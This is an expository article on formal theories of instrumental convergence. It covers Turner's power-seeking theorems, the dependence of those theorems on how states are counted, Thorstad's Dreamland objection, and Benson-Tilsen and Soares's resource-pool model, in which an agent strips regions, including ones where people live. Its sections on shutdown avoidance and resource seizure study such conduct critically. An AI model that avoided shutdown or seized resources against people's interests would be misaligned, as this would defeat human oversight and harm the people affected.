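# Resource-based models of convergent instrumental goals

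## Why counting reachable states depends on how states are divided

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different aims will tend to pursue some of the same means. An agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about results, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. Its final goal is whatever it values for its own sake. Economists and computer scientists usually represent a final goal by a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. A convergent instrumental goal is a means that helps with a wide range of final goals. Money is an example, because a stamp collector and a founder of hospitals can both use more of it, even if neither values it for its own sake.

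Theorists have tried to turn the claim into mathematics in two ways. Most of the theorems rely on counting the states of the world that an agent can reach through each of its choices. A smaller body of work starts from resources that an agent can shift from one use to another, such as energy, matter, computing power or money. A known weakness of the counting theorems is that their conclusions can reverse when the same world is described in more or less detail.

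### The informal claim about resources

In *The Basic AI Drives*, a pioneering paper on the subject, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These include acquiring resources and using them efficiently. He reasoned that systems that improve themselves will come to express their goals as utility functions and act roughly as rational economic agents, and that such agents can use more resources. His later restatement, *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), gives the example of a chess robot. The robot needs computing resources to run its algorithms and could use extra money to buy chess books and hire tutors, so it develops the subgoal of getting more of both.

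Later writers often quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of the thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom calls some instrumental values convergent because attaining them would raise the chance of realising the agent's goal for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He argues that agents would seek resources because, with mature technology, they could use time, space, matter and free energy for almost any purpose. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to build defences for it and computers that plan better for it. Bostrom also allows exceptions. An agent that cannot expand easily, or that is surrounded by equally strong rivals, may not benefit overall from gathering more.

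Even if something would be useful to an agent, whether the agent will pursue it is open to dispute. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) treats these as separate claims. For example, Thorstad has many uses for money but would not rob a bank tomorrow, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. The claim about usefulness also has a gap, because neither Omohundro's drives nor Bostrom's "wide range" includes a way to measure how many goals a given means serves.

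### Counting end states

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) supplied such a measure in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used Markov decision processes, the standard model of step-by-step choice in reinforcement learning (the branch of AI that trains programs by reward). A Markov decision process has a list of states, like the positions in a board game, a list of actions, like the moves, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state for each state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

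A reward function, which serves as the utility function, gives each state a number that the agent receives whenever it is in that state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. At γ = 1/2, each step of delay halves a reward's value; when γ is close to 1, each step barely reduces it. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy earns the largest discounted total that the reward function allows.

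Turner and colleagues fix the states, actions and transition rule but leave the reward function unspecified. They then ask which action would be optimal for most possible reward functions.

In a small diagram that Turner has used, the agent begins at a state with two exits. Going down takes it to a single end state, where it stays forever. Going right takes it to a junction, where it can enter one end state or go on to another junction that leads to two more, so three end states lie to the right. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward. With almost no discounting, the agent earns nearly all its reward in the end state where it settles, so an optimal policy heads for the one with the highest reward. Going right is therefore optimal for three quarters of reward functions, and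 going down for one quarter.

The same arithmetic gives a measure of power. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over many reward functions, of how well an optimal agent can do from there on. This is the average of (1 − γ)/γ × (V − R), where V is the best discounted total reward available from the state and R is the state's own reward. Subtracting R leaves only future rewards, and the factor (1 − γ)/γ stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the best of n independent draws averages n/(n + 1). The lone end state therefore has a power of 1/2, and the power of the junction on the right, which leads to three end states, approaches 3/4 as γ approaches 1.

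The main theorems take any reward function, with no random draw, and consider every way of reassigning its numbers to the states. In the diagram, four different rewards can go to the four end states in 24 ways. The highest falls on the lone end state in 6 of them and on the right-hand side in 18. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the futures available through one action include a relabelled copy of those available through another, then, given some conditions on which states the agent can reach, at least as many reassignments favour the first action as the second. A related result covers shutdown for agents that maximise average reward. Designers often model shutdown as one inescapable end state, and most reassignments put the best reward somewhere else. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, where death leads to a single "game over" screen and staying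 alive leads to thousands of other possibilities. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, including those that look nothing like the game's real score.

According to this counting argument, most goals favour an option because more states can be reached through it. The argument therefore depends entirely on what is listed as a separate state.

### One end state or a million

Suppose that the lone end state is really a million states that look alike to us. The agent might be a robot that can come to rest on any of a million spots before it switches off, and a more careful description records which one. The robot and the room are unchanged, but there are now 1,000,003 end states, only three of them to the right, and the share of reward functions that favour going right falls from three quarters to 3 in 1,000,003. The power of the position below, from which the robot picks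 its spot, rises from 1/2 to almost 1. Reassigning the rewards instead of drawing them at random does not help, because there are now 1,000,003 end states to assign them to. Turner set out this objection in a post, *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, in order to answer it.

Describing states more coarsely causes a similar problem. A reader of the post proposed a version of Pac-Man with three states: the start, the red ghost, and living happily ever after. Each choice then leads to one end state, so neither has an advantage.

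If the lone end state is split into a million fragments that all inherit a single reward drawn for the original state, going right keeps its three quarters. That share collapses only if each fragment gets its own draw. More generally, a refinement, meaning a redescription that splits one item into several, preserves the result if goals do not depend on the new distinctions but overturns it if goals vary freely across them. The counting argument therefore needs a list of the things that can be valued separately, and the physical layout of the environment does not supply one. This dependence on how one divides the world into distinct states is the individuation problem. Philosophers of probability have long known a related problem with the principle of indifference, the advice to give equal probabilities to possibilities when one has no reason to prefer any of them, because the resulting probabilities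 depend on which possibilities one lists.

Turner quotes another version of the objection, from a commenter called "ofer". In this example, a student records every action in a blog that no one reads, and the blog's contents are part of the state. Two different histories can then never end in the same state, because the blogs differ. Paths that used to rejoin now stay separate, so the map of states becomes a tree that branches equally at every point. With two actions available at each of ten steps, for example, either opening move leads to 512 distinct final states. Any two positions that the student might occupy at a given step therefore have equal power, and keeping options open no longer gives an advantage.

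Both sides of the debate came to accept that the blog example has a limit. The tree stays regular only if the agent's choices keep leaving separate traces whatever happens to the agent. If something destroys the student or cuts off all of the student's influence, the writing stops and that branch stops dividing. Splitting the single end state into a million states does not depend on this condition.

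### Turner's reply

Turner at first agreed that the theorems rest on subjective modelling choices, but then changed his mind. In the same post, he argues that a reinforcement-learning agent interacts with the world through an interface its builders specify. A state encoding determines what the agent can observe, such as the possible camera images or Pac-Man screens. An action encoding determines what it can do, such as send one of ten numbers to its motors. If the agent's next observation depends only on its current observation and latest action, the two encodings and the real environment together determine the whole model, so no one can invent extra states.

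Turner treats the claim that "game over" is secretly five googolplex different states as a claim about the encoding, and calls it "both falsifiable and false". (A googolplex is a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros.) Anyone who knows the encodings and the rules of the game can check the claim without running any policy. If it were true, designers could in principle write reward functions that distinguish all five googolplex endings, and Turner accepts that optimal policies would then tend to run into the ghost.

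The reply answers the objection that one can get any result by redescribing a fixed agent. Turner also stands by it when its implications are hard to accept. In the discussion below the post, a critic described a sales chatbot whose state is all the text written so far, including messages sent after the customer has closed the browser window. Power is constant in that model, and Turner agreed that it contains no convergent instrumental goals. The critic then let the state record the position of every atom in an Earth-like world, into which the agent's messages appear as if by magic, and argued that a message that tricked someone into seizing the world's computers would now surely be useful. Turner answered that if every sequence of messages leads to its own state, this world has the same structure as a bare list of messages, however many people and machines it contains. No particular message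 in such a list is best under most reward functions.

The counting argument may predict nothing for a very detailed description of a world much like ours. The reader who proposed the three-state Pac-Man suggested that models need enough states to perform well but few enough to stay simple, so workable models may cluster around a compromise and mostly agree about power. This is a reasonable hope, and it might explain why the theorems look right in small examples, but nobody has yet established it.

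### Dreamland

The encoding reply assumes that the extra states are imaginary. Thorstad's paper of June 2026 describes a case in which somebody builds them. In an environment from Turner and colleagues, the agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down for good. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with a large network called Dreamland. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, but can never leave. Each state corresponds to a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do in either room. The theorem used to predict that the agent would avoid shutdown then implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland.

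Thorstad argues that this leaves defenders of the counting argument with a dilemma. They can accept that most agents would go in, but then designers could remove the danger just by telling their agents about Dreamland. Alternatively, they can say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are much the same and would value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but it abandons the method of counting. If a thousand kinds of sheep-counting deserve no more weight than one shutdown state, then the fact that shutdown is only one state is not good evidence that agents would avoid it.

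Turner's appeal to encodings does not remove the difficulty, because here the encoding does contain the additional states. The appeal pushes a defender towards accepting the first conclusion. Dreamland shows that a correct list of states can still be a poor guide to what an agent is likely to care about.

Thorstad gives the example of a person who can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and who values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. If the four numbers are reassigned in every possible way, three quarters of the reassignments favour a crime. This does not show that the person came close to being a criminal, and adding more crimes to the list would raise the fraction without raising the risk. Turner and colleagues concede part of this in advance, noting that their "most" weights every reassignment equally, although some may be likelier in practice, and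 that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to find the reassignments that do not reward harmful power-seeking. This claim about the difficulty of design may well be true, but the count does not establish it.

### When nobody knows the encoding

One can look up the encodings for an existing program, but the thesis of Omohundro and Bostrom is mainly about machines that do not exist yet. To make predictions about them, Turner proposes considering the underlying environment and the encodings that designers might supply, choosing for each encoding a distribution over the reward functions one expects, and seeing what the theory predicts. Turner argues that beliefs about all of these leave no subjective freedom, but the prediction then depends heavily on those beliefs. A forecaster who expects future agents to represent shutdown as one state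 and everything else in fine detail will predict resistance to shutdown. Another who expects agents to distinguish many ways of being switched off and represent the rest coarsely can predict the opposite from the same theorems. Turner thought it plausible that the choice of encoding makes little practical difference, but did not assert it.

Training adds a further unknown. In May 2023 Turner added a note to an earlier exposition of the theory, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected that it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. Rewards shape a system during training, but the system need not end up valuing reward. If he is right, the encoding shows which states designers can reward separately, but not which differences the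 trained system will care about. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, had by then extended the theory to many more kinds of agent. It drops the assumption of optimal policies and covers any procedure whose choices one can redirect from some outcomes to others by changing a parameter. The extended theory still begins with a list of outcomes, so someone must still decide where one outcome stops and the next begins.

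Resources were central to Omohundro's and Bostrom's claims, but the theorems of Turner and colleagues concern options and end states. Their paper only conjectures that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of other agents. Bostrom didn't count states when he reasoned about matter and energy; he argued that more of them helps an agent because they have so many uses. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares had already built a formal model on that idea, in which an agent divides a common stock of resources among separate regions of the universe. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, examines it alongside Turner's work and calls them two of the best-known theorems of this kind. Their model raises the question of whether an argument that starts from resources can avoid counting states.

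## The multi-region model: regions, actions and a shared pool of resources

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model an agent that acts in every region at once and can use resources gained in one region in any other. Events in one region can affect another only through this shared pool of resources. They intended the model to capture Omohundro's intuitions in a formal notion of a convergent instrumental goal, not to be surprising.

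The paper came out of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares was executive director. MIRI announced it in a November 2015 post, *New paper*, ahead of a workshop at a large AI conference the following year. Benson-Tilsen and Soares credit the core idea to Benya Fallenstein. The model is still unusual. Most of the power-seeking theorems that Thorstad surveyed in June 2026 built on the work of Turner and colleagues, and this paper was the exception.

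### Regions and actions

The model has n regions, numbered from 1 to n. At each time step, region i is in one state from a finite set S_i of possible states, and the agent chooses one action for it from a finite set A_i. If the region is in state s_i and the agent takes action a_i, the transition function T_i gives its next state, T_i(a_i, s_i). The same action in the same state always has the same result. Each A_i includes the action HALT, which the agent must choose in every region to end its plan.

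Nothing outside a region affects its next state except the agent's choice. For example, smoke from a factory in region 1 can't drift into region 2.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the model with a toy example, the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of m bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X. The 0 and the 1 stand for two ordered arrangements of some part of the region, and X stands for a disordered part. At each step, the agent can burn at most one bit and flip at most one bit in each region. Burning a 0 or a 1 permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. Flipping turns a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0 and uses one unit of energy, which the agent must first allocate to that region.

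A 0 is as good a fuel as a 1 because the energy comes from order. *Information flows in nanomachines* (2023) describes a real counterpart in physics, tiny engines that extract work from heat while scrambling an orderly memory, which serves as their fuel.

### The pool

The agent can use resources as well as actions. At time t it holds a resource pool R^t, a set of resource tokens that it can allocate among the regions. A token could be one unit of energy. The allocations must be disjoint, so no token can go to two regions at once. The agent may also leave tokens unallocated.

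Let R_i be the set of tokens that the agent allocates to region i, and let A_i(R_i) be the set of actions in A_i that are available with those tokens. HALT is available even with no tokens, so the agent always has at least one move. In a Bit Universe with four bits per region, an agent without energy has five options in a region, because it can burn any one of the four bits or none. With a unit of energy, it can combine each of these options with flipping one of the four bits or none, which makes up to 25 actions, though some are pointless, such as burning an X.

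A resource transition function, T^R_i, then gives the set of tokens that the agent gets back from region i. This set depends on the allocation, the action and the state of the region. The next pool consists of everything the agent gets back, together with everything it did not allocate:

R^(t+1) = (R^t − all allocated tokens) ∪ T^R_1(R_1, a_1, s_1) ∪ … ∪ T^R_n(R_n, a_n, s_n)

The symbol ∪ stands for union, the set of everything that belongs to at least one of the sets it joins.

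The agent can therefore get back tokens it allocates to a region. For example, if it allocates two units of energy and flips one bit, it gets one unit back. A region can also yield more than the agent put in. The general definition has no conservation law, but a modeller can build one into the functions, as the Bit Universe does by making each burned bit permanently useless.

A strategy is a full schedule of actions and allocations. It is feasible if each state and each pool follows from the previous ones by these rules, the agent never allocates tokens it does not hold, and the allocation to each region makes the agent's action there available. In the last condition, the paper's formal list mistakenly uses the whole pool instead of the region's own allocation, which would let a single unit of energy enable flips in every region at once. The main text has the intended rule.

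### What the agent maximises

The agent has a separate utility function U_i for each region, and its total utility is the sum:

U(s) = U_1(s_1) + U_2(s_2) + … + U_n(s_n)

The agent values only the final state, not the route to it or any tokens left in the pool. It carries out a feasible strategy with the highest total. Several strategies may tie, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares do not specify which one the agent picks, because their theorems concern the whole set of optimal strategies.

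In the Bit Universe, each region i has a nonnegative weight w_i, and U_i is w_i times the number of 1s in the region. The agent therefore wants as many 1s as possible, especially in regions with high weights.

Summing utility over regions rules out many goals. Suppose an agent wants two one-bit regions to match, and assigns utility 1 to a match and 0 to a mismatch. If its utility were a sum over regions, U(0,0) + U(1,1) would equal U(0,1) + U(1,0), because both sides add up the same four regional utilities. But the left side is 2 and the right side is 0. Additive utility also excludes a collector who wants one copy of a rare stamp and does not care where it is, because a second copy in another region would add as much utility as it would if the first did not exist.

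Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept this restriction because they want to describe an agent that values a region only as a means. If utility is a sum over regions, an agent does not care about region i exactly when U_i gives every state of that region the same number. Their theorems are about what such an agent does to the region.

### A worked example

In a small example, there are two regions with four bits each. Region 1 is 1 0 0 X, with weight 1, and region 2 is 0 1 0 1, with weight 3. The agent starts with one unit of energy, e. If it halted immediately, its utility would be 1 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 7.

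Instead, the agent allocates e to region 2 and nothing to region 1. In region 1 it burns the first 0, which needs no energy and yields a new unit of energy, f. In region 2 it flips the first 0 to a 1, which uses up e, so the region yields nothing. The agent left no tokens unallocated, so its next pool is just {f}. If it halted now, its utility would be 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10.

In the second step, the agent allocates f to region 2, flips the last 0 there and does nothing in region 1. It then halts.

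| Time | Region 1 (weight 1) | Region 2 (weight 3) | Pool | Utility if the agent halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 0 0 X | 0 1 0 1 | {e} | 7 |
| 1 | 1 X 0 X | 1 1 0 1 | {f} | 10 |
| 2 | 1 X 0 X | 1 1 1 1 | empty | 13 |

No plan has a utility above 13. If region 2 ends with fewer than four 1s, the total is at most 9 + 3 = 12. Filling region 2 takes two units of energy, so the agent has to burn at least one bit to get the second unit. The remaining bits and energy are enough for only one 1 in region 1. The optimal plan isn't unique, because the agent could also burn the last 0 in region 1 during the second step and end with a spare unit of energy and the same utility.

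Thorstad's 2024 paper restates the model, with some differences, as the "Regional Allocation Model". In his version of the Bit Universe, the agent can burn only 1s and flip only 0s, so it would have to burn region 1's only 1 to fill region 2 and could finish with no more than 12. Thorstad also adds up utility over all time steps, which gives the agent a reason to improve valuable regions early. In the original, which is used in what follows, only the last state matters.

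### Why spare resources do no harm

Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that resources "are never detrimental" because they can only lead to more freedom of action. This follows from how the pool works, so it does not need a separate axiom.

With extra tokens at the start, the agent's best available result is at least as good as it would be without them. The agent can follow any strategy that was feasible before, taking the same actions, making the same allocations and leaving the extra tokens unallocated. The regions then go through the same states and yield the same tokens. The union carries the extra tokens forward, so the pool at every step contains everything it would have contained without them, and the strategy remains feasible. It also ends in the same state and therefore has the same utility.

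Economists call the ability to get rid of something at no cost free disposal. In this model, the agent doesn't need to dispose of extra resources, because it can ignore them. The argument also works if allocating more tokens to a region makes fewer actions available there. For example, if a workshop is so full of equipment that nobody can move, the agent can put less there.

Many real goods cost money to get rid of. Owners of large power stations sometimes pay customers to take electricity because shutting down the station would cost more. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) states more generally that extra options can't lower the best value an agent can attain, provided that the old options keep their values and remain available at no extra cost. The paper adds that acquiring resources in practice may change the environment, take time or provoke a response, and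 that an analysis has to include these effects.

The multi-region model can represent some of these drawbacks more easily than others. Acquiring resources takes an action, which can use up tokens or damage something the agent values. For example, burning a 1 in region 2 of the worked example would lower the agent's utility by 3 points. But merely holding a token has no effect on any region, because the transition functions do not depend on the pool. A rival therefore cannot respond to the agent's wealth by starting an arms race. To include this possibility, a modeller would have to represent at least some of the agent's wealth in the state of the rival's region.

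### Storage, transport and waiting

Under the formula for the next pool, tokens that the agent does not allocate stay in the pool indefinitely, so storage uses no tokens. Tokens from one region are available in every other region at the next step, so transport also uses no tokens and takes the same time regardless of distance.

Computing time is an important resource that can't be stored. *Two-Sided Market Design for Goods with Perishable Utility* (2025) studies markets in which people rent out idle devices for limited periods. Any unused capacity is lost when the period ends. In the multi-region model, an unallocated token can't vanish. A modeller could get a similar result by adding a clock to each region's state and making certain actions ineffective after a deadline. The agent would still have the expired token, but it would be useless.

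Transport losses are easier to add. Suppose energy from region 1 loses half its value on the way to region 2. The modeller can represent that energy with its own kind of token and require two of these tokens for each flip in region 2. In the worked example, the agent would then have to burn both of region 1's 0s to get its second flip. It could still reach 13, but it would use up more of region 1.

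The agent also loses nothing by waiting. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that certain plans in the Bit Universe are not optimal by adding steps to the end of them, which assumes that the agent has no deadline. There is no discount rate either, so a plan that takes a million steps is as good as one that takes two if both end in the same state. The agent therefore has no reason to leave a small or remote source of energy alone to save time.

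These assumptions are all reasonable in a simple model, but each makes gathering resources more likely to be worthwhile. A conclusion about the real world therefore needs an argument that the burdens of storage, transport and delay do not outweigh the value of the resources.

### How general is the model?

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call their notion of a resource "very general" and give two examples beyond energy and matter. The first is technology, meaning machines and techniques that convert some resources into others. For example, a furnace could be a token. To smelt ore, the agent must allocate the furnace and some ore to the same region, and it gets back the furnace and some metal. Machines need no special rule because the resource transition function already determines which tokens come back.

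The second example is space travel. At first, the agent's actions have no effect in a distant region. To change this, the agent has to obtain and spend particular resources that represent the prerequisites for getting there. The region's state could then record that a spacecraft has arrived, and other actions could begin to have an effect there. As in Bostrom's informal argument, travel is useful in the model because the agent can improve the new region by its own standards or use the region's resources for something else.

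Almost anything that affects which actions are possible can be a token in this framework, including a licence, a password or a favour that someone owes the agent. The framework fits knowledge less well. People can use a furnace design in many places at once, but the disjointness rule allows each token to be in only one region at a time, so a modeller would need to add a separate copy of the design for each region.

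A flexible notion of a resource does not make the whole model general. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their conclusion about agents seizing resources holds under "a very general set of assumptions". Tarsney (2025) disagrees in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He points out that the model has discrete regions and particular rules for how regions change, how the agent allocates resources and how those resources generate new ones. He thinks results that depend on such substantial assumptions can give only limited support to Bostrom's thesis, which is about "a wide range of situations".

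This criticism is fair, but it applies more to some assumptions than to others. The rules for how resources grow are not very restrictive, because the resource transition functions can take almost any form. The separation of regions and the additive utility are much more restrictive, because the modeller cannot relax them by choosing different functions. Tarsney also objects that theorems of this kind assume an agent that maximises a discounted sum of rewards over time. That is true of the work by Turner and colleagues, but not of the original multi-region model, in which utility depends only on the final state.

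The model also differs from theirs in how it handles the variety of possible goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems take one utility function at a time and compare the strategies available to an agent that has it, without counting states or averaging over ways of valuing them. One could still rewrite the model as a Markov decision process by treating the states of all the regions and the contents of the pool as one large state. The two regions in the worked example have 81 possible states each, which makes 6,561 joint states before including the pool.

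### Limitations that the paper acknowledges

Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that independent regions are not entirely realistic. In real physics, influences spread from each place to its surroundings without stopping at any intrinsic boundary. Whoever applies the model therefore has to draw boundaries that let the agent act in each region separately and value each one separately. These two requirements may conflict. For example, a river basin might be a sensible unit for predicting the effects of a dam, while the people who care about the river value a landscape that extends across several basins.

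A second limitation is that the agent always finds the best feasible strategy, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares say would require it to be more or less omniscient. Even in the worked example, an agent with no energy could choose among 25 combinations of burning per step, many of them pointless, which gives about 95 trillion sequences over ten steps. Practical systems have to use approximations. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that if a perfect maximiser would strip a region of its resources, a powerful system that approximates one would very probably do the same if it could work out how. They add that the model can't show when a particular limited system would start to behave this way.

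Because of this limitation, the model does not capture one of the main examples in the informal argument. Omohundro's chess robot wants more computing power to think better, but an agent that already finds the best plan without using any resources has no use for a faster computer. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest that a version of the model with limited agents might reveal further convergent instrumental goals, such as acquiring computing power or learning facts that are hard to compute.

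The agent stands outside the universe it acts on. It has no body in any region and cannot die, so the model deals awkwardly with self-preservation, another of Omohundro's drives. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe some ways around this that they call somewhat ad hoc. The model could represent death by having certain states of certain regions leave the agent with only actions that have no effect. It could represent computing power by letting the agent's actions work only once every hundred turns, or more often if the agent had the right resources.

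The proposed way of representing the agent's death is hard to fit into the model's definitions. If the agent's body is in region 1, destroying it has to stop the agent from acting in region 2. But what happens in region 2 depends only on that region's state, the agent's action and the tokens allocated there, so the effect would have to pass through the shared pool. For example, the body might produce tokens that the agent uses up whenever it acts in other regions. An agent that had saved enough of these tokens could then keep acting after its death.

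The model doesn't treat other agents, including humans, as a special case either. They are part of a region, and their behaviour is part of how the region responds to the agent's actions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the model can handle such cases only if we assume the agent has general methods for predicting the results of its actions in a region, whether or not anyone lives there.

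## Why an agent takes resources from a region it does not care about

Suppose people live in a region h and the agent is indifferent to h, meaning that it gives every state of h the same utility. Some writers, including the physicist Frank Tipler, expect a powerful AI to leave such people in peace. Tipler has argued that resources are too abundant for powerful machines to bother with ours. Benson-Tilsen and Soares built their model partly to answer him. They prove three theorems about when an agent takes resources from a region it cares about little or not at all.

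### Null actions and cheap lunches

An action in region i is null if the agent gets back no token beyond those it allocated there. In symbols, T^R_i(R_i, a_i, s_i) ⊆ R_i, where ⊆ means "is a subset of". A non-null action yields at least one new token, and what counts as new depends on how the modeller labels the tokens.

A null action can still change a region substantially. In the Bit Universe, flipping a bit is null because it uses up a unit of energy and yields nothing, so an agent could flip every bit in a region using only null actions. The definition therefore classifies actions by whether they give the agent something it can use elsewhere, not by how much they disturb the region.

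A cheap lunch is a plan for one region in which every action returns all the tokens it used and at least one action also yields a new token. For example, the agent might allocate a drill to a quarry and get back the drill and a load of stone. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no tokens, such as burning a bit in the Bit Universe.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares want cheap lunches to include actions that eventually return the resources they use, such as building solar panels. But their formal definition requires each action to return its tokens at once, so a panel that uses energy now and returns it ten steps later is not a cheap lunch. The definition is this strict because another region might need the energy in the meantime. As a result, the theorems do not directly cover most mines, farms or power stations, which lose money before they make any. A modeller would have to treat building the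 panel and recovering the energy as one long step.

A cheap lunch must also fit with what the agent does in other regions. It is compatible with a strategy if, at every step, it uses only tokens that the strategy allocates to the same region or leaves unallocated. For example, if the strategy allocates the drill to another region on the third step, no compatible cheap lunch can use it on that step.

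### Why a cheap lunch does no harm

Lemma 1 concerns a feasible strategy that takes only null actions in region i. It states that if there is a compatible cheap lunch in region i, the agent can replace its null actions there with the cheap lunch, change nothing else, and still have a feasible strategy. If the agent is indifferent to region i, the new strategy also has the same utility as the original.

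The proof extends the earlier argument that spare resources do no harm. The agent starts with the same pool under both strategies, and at each step the other regions receive and return the same tokens. In region i, the old strategy gets back at most what it puts in, while the cheap lunch gets back everything it puts in and sometimes more. The new pool always contains everything in the old one, so the agent never runs short of tokens. Every other region ends in the same state under both strategies, and the agent does not care how region i ends.

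By Theorem 1, if some optimal strategy has a compatible cheap lunch in a region to which the agent is indifferent, then some optimal strategy takes a non-null action in that region. If the original strategy does not already take one, Lemma 1 lets the agent add the cheap lunch without losing utility. A free lunch uses no tokens and is therefore compatible with every strategy, so if such a region contains one, the conclusion holds whatever the agent values elsewhere.

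This result is weak because it shows only that the agent might as well take the resources. Suppose that every bit outside h is already a 1. An agent that does not care about h then neither gains nor loses by burning the bits in h, so burning them and leaving them are both optimal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares introduce the theorems with a stronger claim, that the agent will take any action that increases its pool unless its utility function gives it a specific reason not to. Theorem 1 does not support this claim, since the agent in the example has no reason to leave the bits alone but may do so anyway. They draw a more careful conclusion from the theorem itself, that it may be very hard to rule out that an agent will take resources from a region it is indifferent to.

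### When the agent must take something

Theorem 2 adds the condition that the resources are useful. Let u be the highest utility the agent can get from all the other regions if it extracts nothing from region i. Suppose the agent could get more than u from those regions with certain extra tokens, and that a cheap lunch in region i would supply these tokens in time without using any that the other regions need. Then, if the agent is indifferent to region i, every optimal strategy includes a non-null action there.

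The proof combines the cheap lunch with the better plan for the other regions. The agent gives every state of region i the same utility, c, so the combined strategy has a total utility above u + c. A strategy that uses only null actions in region i gets nothing new from the region, so the agent could do the same things everywhere else without it. Such a strategy therefore gets at most u from the other regions and at most u + c in total, so it cannot be optimal.

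Theorem 3 extends the result to an agent that cares somewhat about region i. Let Δu be the difference between the highest and lowest utilities that the agent gives to states of that region. If the better plan for the other regions has a utility above u + Δu, every optimal strategy still includes a non-null action in region i. In the least favourable case for the proof, the cheap lunch leaves region i in its worst state, while a strategy that extracts nothing leaves it in its best. Even then, the combined strategy loses at most Δu in region i and gains more than Δu elsewhere.

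Theorems 2 and 3 describe a feature that all the best plans share, but none of the proofs identifies the plan the agent will choose. Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare this to playing a much stronger chess program, whose next move you can't predict even though you can be confident that it will win. They also say that "most agents" will have a strong incentive to take such resources, but this is a claim about the range of possible goals, which the proofs do not address.

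### A case with two regions

A small Bit Universe shows how much depends on Δu. Region a has four bits, 0 0 0 0, and weight 1. Region h also has four bits, and its weight is w. The agent starts with no energy.

Without energy from h, the best the agent can do is burn two bits in region a and use the energy to flip the other two, so u = 2. If it burns all four bits in h instead, it can flip all four bits in a, so u = 4. This takes five steps, because the agent can burn only one bit per region at each step and each unit of energy arrives one step before the flip that uses it. Burning is a free lunch, and burning h raises u from 2 to 4, so if w = 0, every optimal strategy takes something from h by Theorem 2. In this case every optimal strategy in fact burns all of h, because the agent can reach 4 only by keeping all of region a's bits and getting four units of energy from elsewhere.

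Now suppose h starts as 1 1 1 1 and w is above 0, so the agent loses some value when it burns bits in h. The table gives the best total for each number of bits the agent burns in h.

| Bits burned in h | Most 1s possible in a | Total if w = 0.4 | Total if w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Each additional 1 in region a uses up two bits of h, because region a can already supply half of what its own improvement requires. Burning h is therefore worthwhile if 2w is less than 1, so the agent burns all four bits when w is below 1/2 and leaves h unchanged when w is above 1/2. At 1/2, burning none, two or four bits gives the same total.

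Theorem 3 gives the same threshold. The agent values the best state of h at 4w and the worst at 0, so Δu = 4w. The theorem applies if 4 is greater than 2 + 4w. At w = 0.6, the right-hand side is 4.4, so the theorem does not apply.

But at w = 0.6, the agent still burns all of h if h starts as 0 0 0 0 instead. The two regions then contain eight 0s, and the agent has to burn one bit for every bit it flips, so it can finish with at most four 1s. It prefers to have all four in region a, where they are worth more, so it uses the bits of h as fuel and ends with a total of 4. If it took only null actions in h, it could reach at most 2.4, by burning all of region a to fill h with 1s. At the same weight, the agent leaves h intact if it starts as all 1s, and if h starts as 1 1 0 0, the agent keeps the 1s and burns the 0s.

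In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's toy model, the agent leaves alone only what it already likes or cannot use. Their claim that "whatever A's values are, it does not leave region h alone", where A is the agent, is too strong, since the agent with w = 0.6 doesn't touch a region of 1s. They prove that an optimal strategy leaves at most one 0 in each region with positive weight. If two 0s remained, the agent could burn one and use the energy to flip the other. A region that starts as all 1s already meets this condition, so the agent may have nothing to do there. They give a similar case, in which the agent burns a 0 in a region it values more to spare a 1 in a region it values less.

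### One token or the whole region

The general theorems guarantee only a single non-null action. In their discussion, Benson-Tilsen and Soares draw a much stronger conclusion, that an agent with no preferences about a region will strip it of resources whenever doing so yields a net gain.

For example, suppose that w = 0 and region a is 0 1 1 1. The agent can get 3 without h and 4 with one unit of energy from h, so by Theorem 2 every optimal strategy burns at least one bit of h. Region a is then full and the agent has no use for the other three bits of h, so a strategy that leaves them is just as good as one that burns them. The agent would still need only one bit if h had a million.

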